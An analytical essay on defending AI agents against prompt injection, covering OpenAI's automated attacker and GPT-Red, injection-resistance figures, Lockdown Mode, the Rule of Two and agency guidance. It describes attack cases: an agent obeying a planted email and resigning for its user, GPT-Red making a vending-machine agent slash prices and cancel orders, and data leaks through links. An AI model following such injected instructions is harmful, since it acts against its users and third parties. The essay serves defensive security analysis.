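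Reinforcement learning suits training an automated attacker because an attack may succeed only after a long series of actions. Most earlier automated tools got a model to print a certain phrase or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the CEO. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed the instructions and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

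OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent, focusing on the attacks that beat the current one, and repeats the search. In December 2025, it gave all Atlas users a model retrained this way. Some attacks also expose weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring, which engineers can fix separately.

OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power, knows its own defenses and can read the model's reasoning, which it hides from users. It reports that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But this doesn't show how many attacks the automated attacker misses. A better measure would be the share of attacks reported by outsiders that it had already found. The December post doesn't give that figure, or the attack success rate before and after retraining.

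In this post, OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and calls deterministic guarantees "challenging". Its stated aim is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever a task allows. That advice is a small architectural defense, because an agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't transfer money there, even if it reads an injected instruction to do so.

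### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a stronger attacker, trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, while the defenders earned one for resisting it and completing their original task, so they couldn't score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training on text.

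By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to GPT-5.5. On a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side made, so the difference may partly reflect effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by contrast, people did better than the automated search. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to use injections hidden in images.

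OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of the machine's agent, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. The machine's fixed minimum price of 50 cents held, but it was far too low to prevent a loss.

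OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. Earlier work on GPT-Red had uncovered a new type of direct injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought". It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same approach to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate per attempt therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

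These figures come from tests with GPT-Red, so Astra faced a kind of attacker it had trained against. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for the injection tests. A model can do much worse against an unfamiliar attacker, as SecOPD's failure against a second attacker showed.

Gray Swan's benchmark provides a partial check, because people wrote its attacks. On 1,810 of them, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an 8.5% chance within 15 attempts would require a success rate of

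1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.59%

per attempt. Differences between scenarios would push the required average higher. The attacks in this benchmark therefore worked at least about three times as often as those in OpenAI's own test.

Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the figures Anthropic published in September, which were 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because those came from a slightly different set of 1,804 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's result varied with the choice of attacks, from 20.0% on Gray Swan's July set to 27.0% on the set OpenAI used. The gap of less than one point between Astra and Gemini therefore means very little.

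Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is more likely to be real, because Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, which should have helped Astra. However, Claude models may be better prepared for Gray Swan's attacks. The 99.79% figure can't be compared with any other company's because OpenAI hasn't shared GPT-Red.

OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two newer models. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it found these models' resistance to jailbreaks had declined and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but OpenAI uses similar methods to train against both, so Astra's results may not hold for its successors.

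### Treating the agent like an employee

In March 2026, OpenAI argued that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into giving away money or information. A classifier can't detect the false claim of authorization in the restructuring email without information about what the company has authorized. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and concludes that developers must also limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

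OpenAI finds where limits are needed by looking for a *source*, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In this case, the email is the source, and sending the employee's details to an outside website is the sink. Safe Url guards such sinks in Atlas and Deep Research. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human employee would have in the same position and to build those.

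This advice is sensible, but limits designed for people may be too loose for a model. Suppose a shop has 1,000 clerks, each of whom can refund up to $100 without approval, and a particular lie fools 1% of them. A swindler who tries it once on every clerk gets about $1,000. If one model handles all 1,000 conversations instead, the swindler can revise the lie until it works almost every time, then use it in every conversation and collect nearly $100,000. No single refund exceeds the limit, so the shop also needs a cap on total refunds and an alarm for sudden increases.

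Employers also rely on accountability. A clerk who ignores the rules may be fired, and one who helps a thief may be prosecuted, so clerks have good reason to ask a manager about a strange request. A model has no job or freedom to lose, so its caution is only as reliable as its training.

Copying also helps the defender. OpenAI can retrain one model and update every user's agent, as it did with Atlas, whereas a shop that discovers a new trick has to warn every clerk, and some will forget. This helps less the longer OpenAI takes to notice a new attack and finish retraining, because the attack may keep working on every copy until then.

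### What Lockdown Mode removes

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a much stricter optional setting, Lockdown Mode, which blocks most of the ways ChatGPT could send data to an attacker.

Suppose a web page contains an instruction for ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's site with a salary figure at the end. During ordinary live browsing, the attacker's server would receive the figure as part of the request if the model followed the instruction and Safe Url didn't intervene. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker wouldn't receive the figure even if the model followed the instruction.

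The next table summarizes the restrictions in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only | Results may be old or missing |
| Deep Research | Off | No long research reports |
| Agent mode | Off | ChatGPT can't carry out tasks on websites |
| Images | None from the web, and possibly none in ordinary answers | Fewer illustrations, though image generation still works |
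| Code written in Canvas | No network access | Programs can't use live data |
| File downloads | Off | Users must upload files for analysis themselves |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Some services, such as Finances and shopping agents, are unavailable |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose what to allow | Depends on the administrator |

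The limits on browsing, research, agent mode, Canvas and downloads are deterministic, because software removes the capability and no injection can restore it. OpenAI says it turned some features off entirely because it couldn't provide strong deterministic guarantees for them.

Apps in managed workspaces are harder to secure because an administrator may allow something dangerous, even if software enforces the administrator's choices exactly. If an agent can post comments on a document that outsiders can read, an injection could make it publish a secret there. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to allow an action that changes anything only if they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot's links.

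OpenAI warns that data could still leak in Lockdown Mode through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat, which they will be most tempted to do when they need a blocked feature. Even with Lockdown Mode on, an injection in an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

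Lockdown Mode greatly helps someone worried about a stolen salary document, because it closes the routes by which the document could leave. The Decoder calls it "a band-aid, not a fix" for prompt injection, which is accurate in that it doesn't make the model itself more resistant.

### The risk for everyone else

OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organizations, then extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*. In February, OpenAI described the intended users as a small, highly security-conscious group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. It considers the setting unnecessary for most people.

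Most users therefore keep features for which OpenAI can't offer a strong guarantee. OpenAI has evidently judged that the features are worth the remaining risk, but it doesn't say what rate of successful attacks it would consider too high. It labels some network features "Elevated Risk", including the Codex setting that gives the coding agent internet access. It promises to remove the label once defenses have improved enough for general use, but it doesn't give a threshold for that either.

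The models OpenAI has released give a rough idea of how much prompt injection risk it accepts. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 27.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Astra still had 8.5%. Ordinary users rarely face attacks this strong, but an executive is a more attractive target for an attacker willing to spend weeks preparing.

However, an attacker can target both executives and everyone else, because sending the same email to more people costs almost nothing. At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, an injection read by a million agents would succeed about 2,100 times. An email carefully tested beforehand could succeed more often than this average, although OpenAI might detect a campaign that large and stop it early.

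One remaining protection for these users is that the agent asks them to confirm before it makes a purchase or sends a message. But the rules for when to ask are part of the agent's instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. OpenAI tested the rules in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the rules, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them.

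OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, and they measure the agent's mistakes in general, not just its resistance to injections. Still, a payment tool that always required the user's approval would block every unapproved payment attempted through it. A browser agent is harder to restrict this way, because software outside the model can't always tell which click completes a purchase.

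## Deciding which agents may be deployed: the Rule of Two and official guidance

Anyone who deploys an agent accepts some residual rate, the attack success rate with all defenses switched on. OpenAI doesn't say what rate would be too high for ordinary ChatGPT users. The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can do and on who has the authority to accept the risk.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

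Some advice ignores how often attacks succeed and considers only what the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, tells users never to give one agent all three things that made EchoLeak possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He wrote mainly for people who connect their own tools. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, and most did so by blocking the route the stolen data took. But no vendor can protect a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool.

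A single tool can combine all three capabilities. A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, could read reports posted by strangers, open private repositories and publish proposed changes that exposed the repositories' contents. Willison doesn't accept filters as a substitute for avoiding the combination. Vendors claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, but he writes that in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade."

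Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers and extends it to harms other than theft. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state, for example by deleting a file or making a payment, or can communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants agents to have no more than two of these three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person who approves its actions or another reliable check.

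The reasoning is that an attack succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach something valuable, and some action carries the data away or does the damage. If software blocks any of these steps, the attack fails even if the model fully follows the injected instructions.

Meta's example is an email assistant much like the one with access to the salary document. If it reads strangers' mail, searches the user's inbox and sends messages unsupervised, it has all three properties, so the rule forbids it. The table shows the permitted versions and Meta's examples of other agents.

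| Properties kept | Email assistant | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |
| A and C | Has no access to real private data, as in a test environment | Research assistant whose browser isn't logged in to any site |
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Coding agent that reads only material from approved authors |

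Most of these versions restrict the third property without removing it. The travel assistant can still make a payment once the user confirms it, so its security depends on the user reading the request.

An agent may also switch between combinations during a session. It could start with A and C and browse the web. Once software has permanently disabled its external communication, it could gain access to internal systems, because it could no longer send out any private data it read. This resembles the agent in Dongol's proof, whose monitor removes dangerous tools before the first untrusted read.

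Meta admits that some of the most popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background agents, where asking a person would be disruptive. It plans to research whether other models could supervise them instead. Using a model this way would bring back a probabilistic defense where the rule had replaced one.

### Attacks that need only two properties

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his trifecta covered only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

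Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers Willison's objection, but it makes the rule depend on what developers count as sensitive. Meta's research assistant can fill out forms on any website, so an injected page could make it post spam in a stranger's comment section. Whether that comment section counts as a sensitive system depends on whose interests the developer considers.

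The other combinations have weaknesses too. An agent with A and B can still give its user a false summary of a contract. Meta treats this outcome as less serious and outside the rule's scope. An agent with B and C reads messages only from trusted senders, but an attacker may have taken over one of their accounts, or a colleague may forward a stranger's email.

A developer can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so it might have seemed only to process untrusted input (A) and access private data (B). But the links in its answers also let it communicate externally (C). Willison calls the ways of sending data out "almost limitless", since loading an image or showing a link can be enough.

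Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security principles, and it is a good first test when used that way. A developer can apply it before writing any code. An agent with all three properties and no supervision clearly needs a different design, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that a design is safe.

### What public agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view in December 2025. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated. He advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools.

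For the email assistant, this means imagining that the stranger can search the inbox and send mail from it. If the company couldn't tolerate that, it should restrict the assistant's tools or not use a language model for the task. David C recommends training the model and marking untrusted text to make attacks harder, but he wants designers to focus more on deterministic limits. He also wants the people responsible for the risk to know that no product can remove it.

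He worries that companies are repeating an old mistake. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

In May 2026, his agency and five others from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published stricter advice, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced on May 1. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out an email assistant that can open the salary document, and probably many agents that companies already use.

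The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that approves purchases. For convenience, its owner gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can use that access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

The agencies require human approval before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Their examples include system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Claude Code's auto mode and ChatGPT's confirmation rules only partly meet this requirement, because their designers write the rules but a model determines when they apply.

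The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, it asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents (NIST, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting, and they asked the government for guidance and standards.

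Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarize more than 80 of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that commenters generally considered indirect prompt injection the greatest threat and model-level defenses insufficient. Several argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. CrowdStrike and Elastic have a commercial interest in recommending such a layer because they sell security software. The Frontier Model Forum's support for one is more telling, because its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also rely heavily on training.

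OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The six agencies recommend its work to organizations assessing the threats to their agents. A ranking helps an organization choose which risks to examine, but doesn't help it decide how much of each to accept.

Neither David C nor the six agencies set a numerical limit on the attack success rate. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention researchers at Princeton who argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. This range is a proposal to NIST, not official guidance, and it concerns reliability in general. An agent that fails one ordinary task in 1,000 may still fail every time on a task an attacker has prepared.

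The agencies consider it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, because existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on numbers. A legal limit tied to a static benchmark would also encourage developers to train against it.

### What a residual rate costs

A company can still estimate what a given success rate would cost it. In the following example, all figures except the two success rates are invented.

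Suppose attackers target 100 of a company's agent sessions every day, or 36,500 a year. In July, Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. At those rates, the company would suffer about 73 successful attacks a year if attackers tried once per session, and about 730 if they tried 15 times.

Let N be the number of attacked sessions per year, p the success rate and L the average loss from a successful attack. Then

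expected yearly loss = N × p × L.

Suppose also that the agent saves the company $200,000 a year. The last column gives the success rate, $200,000 / (N × L), at which the expected loss would cancel out that saving.

| Result of a successful attack | Loss each time | Yearly loss at 0.2% | Yearly loss at 2.0% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summary that the user soon corrects | $20 | $1,460 | $14,600 | 27% |
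| Payment that the bank reverses | $500 | $36,500 | $365,000 | 1.1% |
| Irreversible payment | $50,000 | $3.65 million | $36.5 million | 0.011% |

At 0.2%, the agent is well worth using for summaries but unacceptable for irreversible payments. The model and the attackers are the same in both cases, but the loss differs by a factor of 2,500, so the acceptable rate does too. A wrong summary can also be expensive if nobody notices the error before signing a contract, so the first row applies only where people check the summaries.

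Reversibility lowers L, the loss from each attack. If the bank can return the money, the company loses only time and fees. L also falls, while p stays the same, if software holds every payment for a day so that someone can cancel it, or caps the total the agent can pay. Training lowers p instead. For the irreversible payments to break even through training alone, the developer would have to reduce p, which is 0.2%, about 18-fold. Capping the loss from each attack at $2,700 would also make them break even, without any change to the model.

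The formula treats N as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. At a success rate of 0.2%, an email that could trigger a $50,000 payment earns its sender an average of $100, and sending another costs almost nothing, so N would grow until something stopped it. An email that only spoils a summary usually earns its sender nothing, so N may stay low.

An average also doesn't show when the losses occur. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it in every session until someone notices, so a year's worth of successful attacks could happen in one afternoon. A company that could absorb 73 losses over a year might not survive them all at once.

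### Three standards for an acceptable risk

One possible standard is that the agent should be harder to deceive than the person it replaces. OpenAI's comparison with a customer-service employee suggests this standard. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, set a higher goal in October 2025, when he wrote that users should eventually be able to trust ChatGPT's agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague".

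This standard favors training, since people also fail sometimes and no one demands a guarantee from them. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped dangerous commands far more often than paid testers did, so an agent may already meet the standard for some tasks. But the comparison should cover total losses, not just how often each is fooled, because one trick can work on every copy of a model. Willison also objects that an AI system, unlike a colleague, can't be held accountable.

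A second standard is that the expected loss should be smaller than the benefit, as in the example above. Under this standard, the better defense depends on the application. A well-trained model may be enough for summarizing public web pages, which fits Willison's 2022 concession that a 95% mitigation is acceptable for some applications. For large payments, the required attack success rate is so low that limiting the loss is usually cheaper. The six agencies similarly tell organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

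The weakness of this standard is that the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. If a recruiter's agent leaks applicants' personal details, the recruiter still saves time, while the applicants suffer most of the harm. Anyone who counts only the recruiter's losses will accept too much risk.

The strictest standard tolerates no catastrophic actions, however large the benefit. It strongly favors architecture, because testing can't confirm the low attack success rates it requires. With 36,500 attacked sessions a year, keeping the yearly chance of even one successful attack below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 3.6 million. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need to see about 11 million independent attacks all fail.

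The agencies come close to this standard when they forbid agents to take high-impact actions without human approval. Software can guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but not that the person pays attention. Removing the capability, as Lockdown Mode does with live web requests, gives a stronger guarantee. Someone also has to list the catastrophic actions in advance, and an attacker may reach the same result through a series of steps that each look harmless.

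A company can apply each of these standards to different actions by the same agent. It could forbid its email assistant from sending the salary document outside the company, weigh risks and benefits for ordinary replies, and accept the model's judgment for summaries. This is more precise than approving or rejecting the whole assistant, but the company has to know what harm each action could cause.

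### Who decides and who pays

The six agencies assign the decision to the organization that designs or operates the agent, and tell that organization to state in its policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise makes its customers' security teams responsible for keeping agents within permitted bounds. It notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining what the agent may do there.

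Individuals have no security team to decide how they should use an agent. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Stuckey advised people to let the agent use their accounts mainly for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites. Willison called such decisions an unfair burden on almost any user. He has a point, because OpenAI knows the measured attack success rates and users generally don't. But users know some things that OpenAI can't, such as whether their inbox contains anything worth stealing.

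Liability could give companies a reason to consider losses that fall on others. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts in negligence cases to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, even if the standard is voluntary. They also expect insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover, and government buyers to write it into their contracts. If such a standard called for a deterministic layer, a company that relied on training alone could find it harder to defend itself in court or to buy insurance.

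Insurance would turn an uncertain loss into a regular cost, but it works best when customers suffer losses at different times. If thousands of insured companies use the same model, one new injection could lead many of them to file claims in the same week. An insurer would therefore have reason to ask for restricted tools and limits on agents' payments, which cap each claim even if the model is compromised.

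Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that a standard could harm competition. Requiring an enforcement layer would benefit companies whose products already include one, and smaller firms would find compliance harder to afford. They don't consider this a major problem yet, because the companies that responded to NIST work on many parts of agent systems and no single group dominates.
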